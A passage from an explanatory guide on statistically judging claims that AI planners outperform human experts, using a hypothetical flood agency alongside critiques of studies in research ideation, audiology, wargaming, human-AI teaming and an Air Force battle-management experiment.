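The agency can then see where its uncertainty comes from. The figures in the table are invented, but they roughly fit the variances the agency estimated earlier. Each typical size is a standard deviation in rubric points. The last column is the typical size squared, divided by the number in the test, and doubled in rows where both sides contribute.

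| Source of uncertainty | Typical size | Number in the test | Variance added to the AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead differs between problems | 0.30 | 40 problems | 0.0023 |
| Raters differ in how much they favour the AI's plans | 0.20 | 12 raters | 0.0033 |
| Planners differ in skill | 0.15 | 20 planners | 0.0011 |
| Other differences between plans | 0.20 | 80 plans a side | 0.0010 |
| Other differences between scores | 0.40 | 240 scores a side | 0.0013 |
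| Total | | | 0.0090 |

The square root of the total is 0.095, so the 95% interval is the measured lead plus or minus 0.19. An analyst who treated all 480 scores as independent would have reported plus or minus 0.10.

Whether more problems or more raters would help most depends on the second row.

| Design | Interval if raters differ in how much they favour the AI | Interval if they don't |
|---|---|---|
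| 40 problems, 12 raters, three per problem | ±0.19 | ±0.15 |
| 80 problems, same planners and raters | ±0.16 | ±0.11 |
| 40 problems, 24 raters, six per problem | ±0.16 | ±0.14 |
| 40 problems, same 12 raters, six per problem | ±0.18 | ±0.14 |

If the raters all favour the AI to the same extent, money is clearly better spent on more problems than on more raters. If the extent varies between raters, 12 new raters help as much as 40 new problems and cost less, because the new problems also require 80 more human plans, each taking up to four hours. Doubling the existing raters' workload helps little in either case.

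Some researchers recommend many more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, on a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than fewer. However, such studies often measure how well a model matches the whole spread of human opinion, which three raters can hardly reveal. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best number of ratings depends on the measure. For comments rated for toxicity, a measure based on the majority verdict did best with one rating per comment, while most measures of the spread did best with 10 to 40.

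Pandita and colleagues also show what happens when analysts ignore the raters' identities. They simulated a comparison of two models, one slightly worse than the other, using 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value was .019 when they ignored which ratings came from the same person, and .045 when they took this into account. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were really none.)

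An AI judge has the same problem, because its thousands of scores all come from one model and one set of instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in two applications, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for choices such as the model and instructions. More data made the ordinary confidence intervals less trustworthy, because they narrowed around an average that still depended on the choice of judge.

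### Whether 40 problems are enough

The agency's margin is 0.2, so the AI passes only if the whole interval lies above −0.2. With an interval of plus or minus 0.19, the AI's measured score can be at most about 0.01 points below the planners'. An AI as good as the planners would pass only 56% of the time, and one that was really 0.1 points better would pass 88% of the time.

This chance of passing is the test's power, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Doubling everything, to 80 problems, 40 planners and 24 raters, would give an equally good AI an 84% chance. The agency should do this calculation before it commissions any plans, using variances from a small pilot. Otherwise it may spend hundreds of hours on a test that an equally good AI could easily fail.

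Having the AI write more plans for each problem would do little to reduce the variance, because chance differences between its plans account for only about 6% of the variance in the table. The extra plans are almost free to generate, but somebody has to rate them. Miller works through a case where repeated answers help much more, in which a model gets each question simply right or wrong. Even there, using six answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by five-ninths, and no number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds.

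Giving both sides the same problems reduces the number of plans needed, because a hard flood lowers both scores and so doesn't affect the difference between them. The reduction is larger when the two sides' scores are more closely correlated. In another of Miller's examples, the correlation is 0.5, which halves the variance of the difference. Miller reports that it falls by a third, but the paper's formula gives a half. The flood agency benefits less because differences between problems account for only 10% of the variation in its scores.

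### When no plan fails

Suppose version 5 of the AI writes 80 plans and the raters find no critical failures. If the true rate of critical failures is p, the chance that n independent plans have none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true rate of 3.7%, 80 plans would have no critical failures 5% of the time, so the agency can't confidently rule out a rate that high, even though the vendor may want to advertise a rate of zero.

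If none of n plans fails, a common shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 ÷ n. For 80 plans, the limit is 3.75%, the same as the failure rate of the agency's own planners. To rule out a rate of 1%, the agency would need about 300 plans without a failure. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model produces a harmful output in one of every 1,000 answers, a test with 313 prompts will find none 73% of the time.

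If the AI tends to make the same mistake in both of its plans for a problem, the agency has closer to 40 independent observations than 80, and the limit rises to 7.5%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) handles this clustering well in a test for false alarms. It found none in 20 components, which gave a limit of 13.9%. Counting the components separately under different operating conditions gave none in 54 observations and a limit of 5.4%. The paper based its verdict on the 20 components and compared 13.9% with a tolerance of 20% that it had fixed in advance.

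A record of no failures also depends on how thoroughly people looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the flood raters catch only 70% of critical failures, the limit rises from 3.75% to about 5.4%.

The same uncertainty affects the agency's gate, which allows the AI's failure rate to exceed the planners' by at most five percentage points. Version 4 was far over that limit. Suppose version 5 and the planners each have three failures in 80 plans. The measured gap would be zero, but its confidence interval would reach 5.9 points even if every plan is treated as independent, so the agency couldn't conclude that the true gap is within five points.

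The agency would need about 230 plans from each side, each for a different problem, to have an 80% chance of showing this for an AI that fails exactly as often as the planners. That is far more than it needs for the rubric scores. But checking a plan against a short list of critical failures takes less time than scoring it, so the agency could run a larger, simpler test for failures alone.

### Six chances to win

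A study that compares AI and human plans on several measures gives each side several chances to win by luck. With six independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). About half of these false positives would favour the AI.

In *Co-Designing Interdisciplinary Design Projects with AI* (Liow, Khan and Ang, 2025), 33 teachers at a workshop in Singapore in June 2025 worked in teams to plan school projects that combined several subjects. They had 30 minutes to plan by hand and 30 minutes with a GPT-based planning chatbot, in an order that varied between groups. They then scored their own plan and another team's from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. The paper reports that the AI-assisted plans scored significantly higher on three of the six.

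Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false win across the six comparisons at 5% or less. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 6, the next with 0.05 ÷ 5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

| Dimension | Reported p | Holm's threshold | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design thinking | .005 | .0083 | Yes |
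| Coherence and flow | .035 | .0100 | No |
| Curriculum alignment | .036 | .0125 | No |
| Assessment strategies | .066 | .0167 | No |
| Clarity of objectives | .262 | .0250 | No |
| Interdisciplinary integration | .623 | .0500 | No |

Only the difference in design thinking remains significant after Holm's correction, and that result is doubtful too. The AI-assisted plans averaged 3.85 on this dimension and the manual plans 3.00, with standard deviations of 1.07 and 1.04. Those figures give a p-value of about .03, not the reported .005, and .03 would not be significant after the correction. Either the reported p-value or one of the standard deviations must be wrong.

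The 38 scores for each dimension also come from only 19 plans, 13 AI-assisted and six manual, because each plan received one score from its authors' side and one from a peer. Liow and colleagues treated the scores as independent. If the two scores for a plan correlate at 0.5, the 38 scores carry about as much information as 25 independent ones. At least seven of the AI-assisted plans had no manual counterpart in the analysis, so the study lost much of the benefit of having the same people plan both ways. The teachers also knew which plans the AI had helped to write, because they scored plans from the condition they had just worked in.

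The paper's effect sizes also need correcting. An effect size should be the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, but most of the figures in the paper's effect-size column match the spread itself. For interdisciplinary integration, the paper gives 0.70 and suggests an advantage for AI, although the manual plans scored higher (4.08 against 3.96). The real effect is about 0.17 in favour of the manual plans. The AI-assisted plans still had the higher average on five of the six dimensions, which would justify a larger, blinded study.

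### One primary measure, chosen in public

Correcting for multiple tests makes each one harder to pass, so it is better to let one test decide the result. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, the US drug regulator's guidance for companies, makes primary endpoints the basis for concluding that a study met its objectives. The flood agency has named the average rubric score as its primary measure. If the AI misses the margin on that score but does very well on communication, the agency can't conclude that the AI succeeded, though it could examine communication in its next test.

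The gate for critical failures doesn't require a correction for multiple testing, because the AI has to pass both the gate and the score, so a lucky result on one isn't enough. Requiring both makes it harder for a good system to pass, which is another reason to calculate the power beforehand.

A new and surprising claim may deserve a stricter threshold for statistical significance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the threshold at .005 instead of .05 for novel claims about cause and effect. It also recommends reporting the size of an effect with a confidence interval, which is more useful to a buyer than knowing only that the result is significant.

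Readers can't tell whether a study chose its primary measure in advance unless the researchers published that choice. Preregistration means publicly filing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows why this matters with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. The simulation tested language models under 2,430 combinations of model, instructions, question and analysis. Results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by picking a combination.

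A planning vendor has the same freedom, because it can try fifty sets of instructions in an afternoon and show the buyer only the best. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers therefore report the exact model version, the full instructions, and what they tried during development. Trying fifty versions isn't misconduct, but the agency should make the vendor disclose it, and should test the chosen version on problems the vendor has never seen.

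The flood agency's registered plan should also contain the margin, the mixed model, the gate, and rules for missing plans and raters who drop out. It should fix the number of problems too, because if the agency checks the result after 20 problems, stops if it is significant and otherwise continues to 40, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 8%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, includes questions about how researchers handled such early stopping and chose their sample size. Software can do much of the arithmetic. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates power and clustered standard errors and applies Holm's correction to every comparison.

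### An AI audiologist and four raters

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong a claim a large and consistent lead can support. The study compared a system built on GPT-5 with 17 practising audiologists. For each of 58 cases, the AI and one audiologist separately interviewed the same simulated patient by text and recommended what to do. Four audiologists scored the transcripts without being told which were the AI's, with two scoring each transcript. Some of the four had also conducted consultations for the study, but none scored their own.

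The AI scored higher in all 58 cases, by an average of 1.35 points on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 1.54. In 115 instances, the same rater scored both transcripts for a case. The AI scored higher in 107 of these, lower in five and the same in three. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis four times, leaving out a different rater each time.

| Rater | AI's lead in this rater's scores | AI's lead without this rater |
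|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.19 | 1.36 |
| R2 | 0.64 | 1.60 |
| R3 | 2.34 | 1.10 |
| R4 | 1.38 | 1.32 |

The lead stays at or above 1.10 when any one of the four raters is left out, so no single rater produced the result. But this check can't detect a preference that all four share, because every repeat uses three of the same people. The raters also disagreed about the size of the lead, with R3's estimate nearly four times R2's.

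The published interval treats the 58 cases as a sample but the four raters as fixed, so it describes how far the AI would lead on similar cases if the same people rated them. To estimate what audiologists in general would think, an analyst can treat the four leads in the table as a sample of four. Their average is 1.39, with a confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.5. The AI still leads, but this interval is nearly six times as wide as the published one. It is only approximate, because the raters saw different cases and R3 scored only those in Chinese.

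The study's most extreme probability has the same weakness, because it treats 112 judgements by four people as independent. It comes from a sign test on the instances without a tie, which gives a probability of less than one in 10²⁰ that chance alone would produce the AI's lead. If we instead count each rater once, and assume each was equally likely to favour either side overall, all four would favour the AI one time in 16.

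A further concern is that the developers built the system using the rubric that raters later used to score it. During development, the AI worked through 73 training cases. Another model scored each consultation on the rubric's 21 items and turned the lessons into rules, 19 of which went into the final system. Some of the rules match particular items, such as checking that the patient has understood. The human audiologists didn't get the rubric for their consultations. Li and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and say that blinding the raters doesn't remove it, because the raters used the same rubric.

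Their data show roughly how much it matters. When the AI scorer assessed the system with and without the rules, the rules added about 0.65 points for history-taking and 0.94 for communication, but only about 0.2 for diagnosis and management. The average of the three is about 0.6 points, compared with a total lead of 1.35. The comparison is loose because nobody had calibrated the AI scorer against the human raters. Part of the gain may also be real, since asking patients about their worries is good practice whether or not a rubric rewards it.

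The scores for clinical reasoning are more informative. The AI scorer gave almost the same scores without the rules (4.58) as with them (4.57), yet the human raters put the AI 1.29 points ahead of the audiologists. Training on the rubric therefore probably doesn't explain the whole lead, unless the AI's polished communication also raised its marks for reasoning.

Li and colleagues fixed their analysis plan before any rater saw a transcript and corrected for testing 21 items, but they did not register the plan publicly. Three of them work for Orka Labs, a hearing-technology company, and a fourth is an intern there. An independent group repeating the study could give the audiologists the rubric beforehand, or have outsiders write a new one that neither side has seen. It should also recruit more raters. With 12 raters who differed as much as the study's four, the interval for the AI's lead would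 shrink from about ±1.1 points to about ±0.45.

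## Testing whether better-rated plans lead to better results

A rater who gives a flood plan 4 out of 5 is predicting that the plan would work. The agency now has 480 such predictions and hasn't checked any of them. A plan can be clear, complete and well argued and still fail because the bus company it relies on has only two drivers on a Sunday. Blinding the raters and measuring their agreement don't reveal this problem, because it doesn't appear in anything the raters read.

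### Research ideas before and after the work was done

Researchers have tested most directly whether better ratings lead to better results by using research proposals, which, like other plans, experts have to judge before anyone carries them out. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024) asked 49 researchers who study language models to write one project idea each. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Another AI model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 experts reviewed them blind. On a ten-point scale, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the humans' averaged 4.84. Overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the AI's ideas and 4.68 for the humans'.

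The AI had far more attempts than the humans. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and entered the ones it ranked highest. The humans spent an average of 5.5 hours on a single idea and typically rated it around the top 43% of their past ideas.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the humans'. Each researcher chose some topics and got a random idea on one of them, without learning who wrote it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed blind.

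| Score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost 1.98 points overall and the human ideas lost 0.63, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = .004). The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four measures, but none of these differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. Three of them are significant only if all 181 reviews of the 43 projects are treated as independent.

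Many of the first reviewers had assumed the experiments would succeed. The second group could see the results, along with missing comparisons and high running costs. Some AI ideas were also impractical. One required a dataset that doesn't exist, and six relied on human ratings, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas didn't shrink the gap.

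Luck in the initial reviews probably explains part of the drop. In the full 2024 study, the AI ideas averaged 5.48 for expected effectiveness, or 5.57 in a second set that one of the researchers picked by hand. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had averaged 6.00, so some of them had probably received generous reviews and would have scored lower on a second review anyway. The 19 human ideas had started slightly below their group's average. If the full-study averages replace these starting scores, the AI ideas' extra loss on effectiveness shrinks from 1.83 points to about 1.1, which is still large. A control group of ideas that nobody carried out, rated again by new reviewers, would have shown how much of this gap was luck.

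The first scores hardly predicted the later ones. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. With so few ideas, a correlation would have to reach about 0.40 for the AI ideas or 0.46 for the human ones to be significant, so the comparison could have missed a modest relationship. The reviewers in the first study agreed on which ideas were good only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

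Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment. *rTaste* (2026), an October study of AI agents' research judgement, still relies on the 2025 result as evidence that the AI's advantage disappeared. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-generated economics research trailed human research by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and 0.90 in execution. This conflicts with the 2024 reviewers' view of the AI's strengths, but the study doesn't test whether experts can predict which ideas will work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and current models may propose more practical projects.

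The flood agency should worry most that AI and human plans with the same score, such as 4, may lead to different results. If scores for AI plans fall 0.3 points more than scores for human plans once the plans are tried, a 0.2-point lead in the original ratings becomes a 0.1-point deficit. The agency needs results from both kinds of plan to check for this.

### Replaying old floods

The easiest results to use are those of past floods. The agency can give the AI and the planners the information that officials had at the time, then compare their plans with what happened. This works well for the river, because the water would have risen at the same speed under any plan. The agency can replay the old gauge readings and check whether a plan's buses would have crossed the bridge in time. The method is less reliable for residents' behavior, because the records show how they responded to the order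 officials gave, but not how they would have responded to an earlier or clearer one.

Hindsight distorts the scoring, because a rater who knows that a levee broke will find early evacuation obviously right, even if the chance of a break was only 20%. Raters should therefore score the plans before they learn the outcome. Agencies also keep more detailed records of disasters than of flood threats that passed without serious damage. A test built from the detailed records will favour whichever side, AI or human, warns of disaster more often.

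The flood may also appear in the AI model's training data. Suppose the AI and the planners would each choose the right response in 60% of unfamiliar floods. If the AI recognises a third of the cases and gets 95% of those right, it scores about 72% without planning any better. Changing the town's name may not be enough, since the date and the height of the crest can identify a flood. It is safer to use floods that happened after the model's training data ends, with web search turned off, or minor ones that never made the news. The agency can also ask the AI which flood a briefing describes and drop the cases it recognises.

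### Simulators and the assumptions in them

A simulator can run every plan against the same flood, which isn't possible with historical records. The agency could vary the crest height and the number of drivers who turn up, run each plan a thousand times, and count the people still at home when the water arrives.

Which plan does better in a simulation may depend on an assumed input. Suppose 1,000 people live behind the levee. Plan A puts every crew on the levee, which then holds 80% of the time, and 90% of residents leave when ordered to. Averaged over all runs, 20 people are at home in a flood (0.2 × 100). Plan B sends one crew to knock on doors, so the levee holds only 70% of the time. If the knocking persuades 96% of residents to leave, the average falls to 12 (0.3 × 40) and plan B does better. If it persuades only 91%, the average is 27 and plan B does worse. The two plans tie at 93.3%.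 More runs would make each average more precise but wouldn't show which percentage is right. The agency should report the percentage at which the better plan changes, and check its records for how people have responded to door-knocking.

Business benchmarks depend on assumptions too. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models as chief executives of invented companies in 13 scenarios. Each model read conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, then decided how much capital to move between business units. The study used fixed rules to score the plans. The models scored 79 to 93 out of 100 for staying within hard limits, but 58 to 70 for moving a suitable amount of capital. Their most common fault was moving too little.

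In one scenario, a growing unit had lost 35% of its market, and the head of operations warned that cutting its funding quickly would cause disruption. Qwen-Plus moved 22% of the capital and scored 88. GPT-OSS-20B heeded the warning by moving 15% in stages and scored 79, although Dai and colleagues call its response the most nuanced. The scoring rules evidently gave boldness more weight than the researchers did when they read the answers. The rules are based partly on business research that links bold reallocation to higher company value, so a cautious model loses points even where that link doesn't hold.

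The benchmark can't show whether AI plans as well as an executive, because no executives took part. Each model attempted each scenario only once. The paper calls the models frontier models, but they include Claude 3.5 Haiku and a nine-billion-parameter model, both well behind the best available in June 2026.

The flood agency can also use its simulator to check the raters, by running all 160 plans and seeing whether, among plans for the same flood, those with higher rubric scores do better. Rating error limits the correlation the agency can find. The average of three raters has a reliability of 0.60, so the correlation would be about 0.77 (√0.60) even if the raters' shared opinion matched the simulated results perfectly. A measured correlation of 0.40 would therefore correspond to about 0.52 without rating error (0.40 ÷ 0.77).

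### Playing against an opponent

A simulator with fixed rules is a poor test of plans that face an enemy or a competitor. Only some wargames include live opponents. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in separate games. Each team chose from 21 actions over two moves.

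GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions at rates not significantly different from the experts', compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 is the oldest and weakest of the three models, so resemblance to experts seems a doubtful measure of skill. The models wrote implausibly harmonious discussions for their teams, and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what they chose.

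These models are long out of date, but the design is still instructive. The experts and the models never played each other, China's response was scripted, and a team's first move didn't change the situation it faced in its second. Lamparth and colleagues also designed the scenario to have no best action. The game could therefore show that AI and experts chose differently, but not whose choices would have worked better.

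In a wargame, a live opponent can exploit a weakness that no rater noticed, but the result also depends on the opponent's skill and on the umpire, whether human or AI. It also takes many games to separate skill from luck. An organiser needs nearly 400 games per planner to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% win rate and a 50% one. Few military staffs could play that many, so wargames are better for finding faults in plans than for ranking planners.

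A flood involves no opponent, but the flood agency can ask an experienced officer to play one by deciding when a pump breaks or a road closes in the test. She will probably choose the worst moment for each plan, which shows how the plan could fail but not how likely it is to fail.

### Forecasts and staged pilots

Planners and the AI can attach forecasts to their plans, such as a 90% chance that the last patient leaves the hospital by hour 14. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the last patient leaves in time and 0.81 if not. Everyone should forecast the same events, or some will pick easy ones.

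The agency can score only the plan it carries out, and a cautious plan is easier to forecast than an ambitious one. Accurate forecasts are therefore evidence that the planner understands the situation, but not that the plan is the best available. *Predictive Credit* (2026) measures how much a research agent's explanation improves predictions of an experiment's results. The flood agency could likewise ask outside forecasters for estimates before and after they read a plan's reasoning. If the estimates don't improve, the reasoning may only sound informative.

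Pilots give the most realistic results and should start small. At first, the AI could write plans that nobody follows during real floods, which would show how well it handles late and contradictory data. Officers could then use its plans for minor floods, with a senior colleague approving each one, and move on to larger floods if those go well. But minor floods are infrequent and don't test the decisions that matter most. Even after 12 minor floods without a critical failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. People may also check the AI's plans more carefully during a pilot than they will two years later.

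### Why better advice may not improve decisions

So far, these tests treat the plan as if it were carried out as written. In practice, a duty officer reads it and decides what to do. Suppose the officer and the AI each face the same 100 yes-or-no decisions.

| Who is right | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 |
| Only the officer | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

The AI is right 80 times and the officer 70 times. If she ignores the AI, she is still right 70 times. If she picks a side at random whenever they disagree, she is right 75 times on average. To do better than the AI alone, she has to pick the right side in more than 20 of the 30 disagreements, so she needs a good sense of when the AI is wrong.

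Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When the AI was better alone, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. When the person was better alone, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person.

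One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the same kind of AI system, which alone was right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, the agency should expect less from human review in the areas where the AI outperforms its officers.

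The results also differed by task: combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, although the gain wasn't statistically significant on its own. Flood planning involves both kinds of task, since an officer may draft a plan with the AI and then choose between three versions. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and most of the experiments predate today's AI assistants, so the averages are a poor guide to how current systems would perform.

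### What trials of AI advice have found

Later trials show several ways good advice can fail to improve results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, against 74% for physicians with only their usual resources, and the difference wasn't significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Most of that advantage didn't carry over to the physicians who had access to the model, perhaps because they ignored good suggestions or asked the wrong questions.

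Other people follow advice too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers made the suggestions wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, or 30%, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Wrong suggestions lowered the very experienced readers' accuracy by about 37 percentage points, so a 30% error rate would lower their overall accuracy by 11 points and a 5% error rate by about two.

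Explanations may not stop biased AI from misleading its users. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations didn't significantly protect the clinicians.

It is hard to predict who will benefit from AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. A trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, reported by Columbia Business School, found nearly the reverse. Half got an AI assistant that gave business advice over WhatsApp, and the rest got static training guides. Over about two and a half months, the researchers found no clear average effect, but businesses that had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, and strong ones did more than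 15% better. Owners of strong and weak businesses had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on and how.

The Kenyan trial is especially relevant to planning because it measured revenue and profit instead of asking experts to rate the advice. A panel could have correctly rated the assistant's answers highly, but it couldn't have foreseen which owners would choose badly among them. Most studies don't measure such outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 reports and found that 86% were positive about people working with AI, but relatively few measured outcomes that matter to patients.

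Other results are more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care, and other work suggesting that training in how to use AI increases the benefit. The paper's own trial, which gave physicians spoken suggestions during simulated consultations, also reports signs of over-reliance.

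Checking a plan can also delay an evacuation, and the delay can do more harm than a slightly better plan prevents. A trial should therefore record when each order goes out as well as how good it is.

### A trial at the flood agency

The agency could randomly assign duty officers to handle simulated floods with or without the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes 33 recommendations for such trials. One is to use a fixed version of the model throughout, because an update partway through would mean testing two systems. Another is to give the control group the same screen with the AI features turned off. Otherwise, the vendor's better maps could improve results and the agency could wrongly credit the AI.

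Officers in the control group may consult a chatbot on their phones, and some in the AI group may never open the system. The guidelines recommend tracking actual use but basing the main result on the groups as assigned. Suppose the AI improves a decision by 0.3 points for anyone who uses it, and 60% of the AI group and 20% of the control group use it. The measured difference between the groups is 0.12 points, or 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.2). The agency can divide this difference by 0.4 to estimate the effect of using the AI, but 0.12 is closer to what it would gain by buying the system if many officers didn't use it.

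The agency should analyse all the officers, not only those who chose to use the AI, since those who did may be more diligent. It should measure everyone's planning skill and experience with AI before assigning them to groups. If officers in the same control room share advice, it should assign whole rooms to groups rather than individual officers.

Such trials need many participants. If earlier studies give no better estimate, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.4 with 80% power requires about 98 officers per group at the usual significance threshold of .05, and about 166 at the guidelines' stricter .005. Finding out whether the AI helps junior officers more than senior ones requires roughly four times as many officers.

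A single agency is unlikely to have that many duty officers, so it could join with others or have each officer handle several floods, half with the AI and half without. Comparing each officer's results with and without the AI requires fewer people, but an officer who has seen an AI plan that includes the pharmacy may remember it later when working without the AI. That would make the AI look less useful than it is.

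The guidelines' template for stating a result requires the population, task, comparison, effect size and period. For the flood agency, it might read: "Among duty officers handling simulated river floods over two months, access to version 4 reduced the number of residents still at home when the water arrived by 12%, with a confidence interval from 3% to 21%, compared with the usual tools." The drafters admit that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies better, though much of the advice comes from long practice in medicine and psychology.

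They also recommend looking for harms, including the loss of skills. An officer who has relied on the AI for a year may plan worse when the network fails, and a two-month trial would be too short to show this. The agency should therefore keep running occasional exercises without the AI after it buys the system, and compare the officers' plans with those they wrote before.

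## Judging and reporting a claim that AI beats the experts

Most buyers will have to decide how much to believe a report that an AI beat human planners elsewhere, without running a trial like the flood agency's. The US Air Force published one such result in January 2026. Only a few of the numbers are public, but a careful reader can still learn a good deal from them.

The experiment was DASH-3, the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, which the Air Force held in Las Vegas in autumn 2025. Six companies and one in-house team built AI tools that propose courses of action to battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. American, Canadian and British personnel also solved problems without the tools. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

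In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, as saying that the best AI solutions showed "97% viability and tactical validity". The humans typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable.

### What the public accounts leave out

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* adds a long interview with Ohlund to the official account. Even with both to hand, a reader can't find out:

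- how many plans, problems and people are behind each percentage
- who judged the plans, and how often the judges agreed
- whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine
- what a plan had to do to count as viable
- how the other AI tools scored
- whether anyone edited or filtered the AI's plans before the judging

If each percentage is a simple share of plans, the test included at least 29 AI plans (28 of 29 rounds to 97%) and 21 human plans (10 of 21 rounds to 48%). At those sizes, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 83% to 99% for the AI and from 28% to 68% for the humans. They don't overlap, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the gap, unless most of the plans came from a handful of problems.

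Biased judges probably don't explain the whole gap either. Suppose 72.5% of the plans on each side were really viable. To produce the published figures, the judges would have had to pass nine in ten of the AI's nonviable plans and reject a third of the humans' viable ones.

The missing definition of "viable" is a bigger problem. If a plan counted as viable only if it specified every supporting aircraft, fuel load and time, software would have an easy advantage over people in a hurry, whose plans might have been sound but incomplete.

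The share of viable options can also be much lower than the share of problems solved. If a crew proposed three options for a problem, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, at least one would be viable 86% of the time. A commander who could tell which options were viable would therefore have a viable one to choose much more often than 48% of the time.

Military experimenters have previously reported who judged their plans and how. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes an experiment from the early 2000s with a planning program called CADET. It used five scenarios from US Army exercises and nine judges, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels. The researchers put the program's output into spreadsheets with the same visual style as the human plans and assigned packages of plans to the judges at random. Across this very small set of scenarios, the judges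 gave both kinds of plan essentially the same grades, although the program's plans took about 20 minutes and the human ones about 16 person-hours.

### What the experiment's leader conceded

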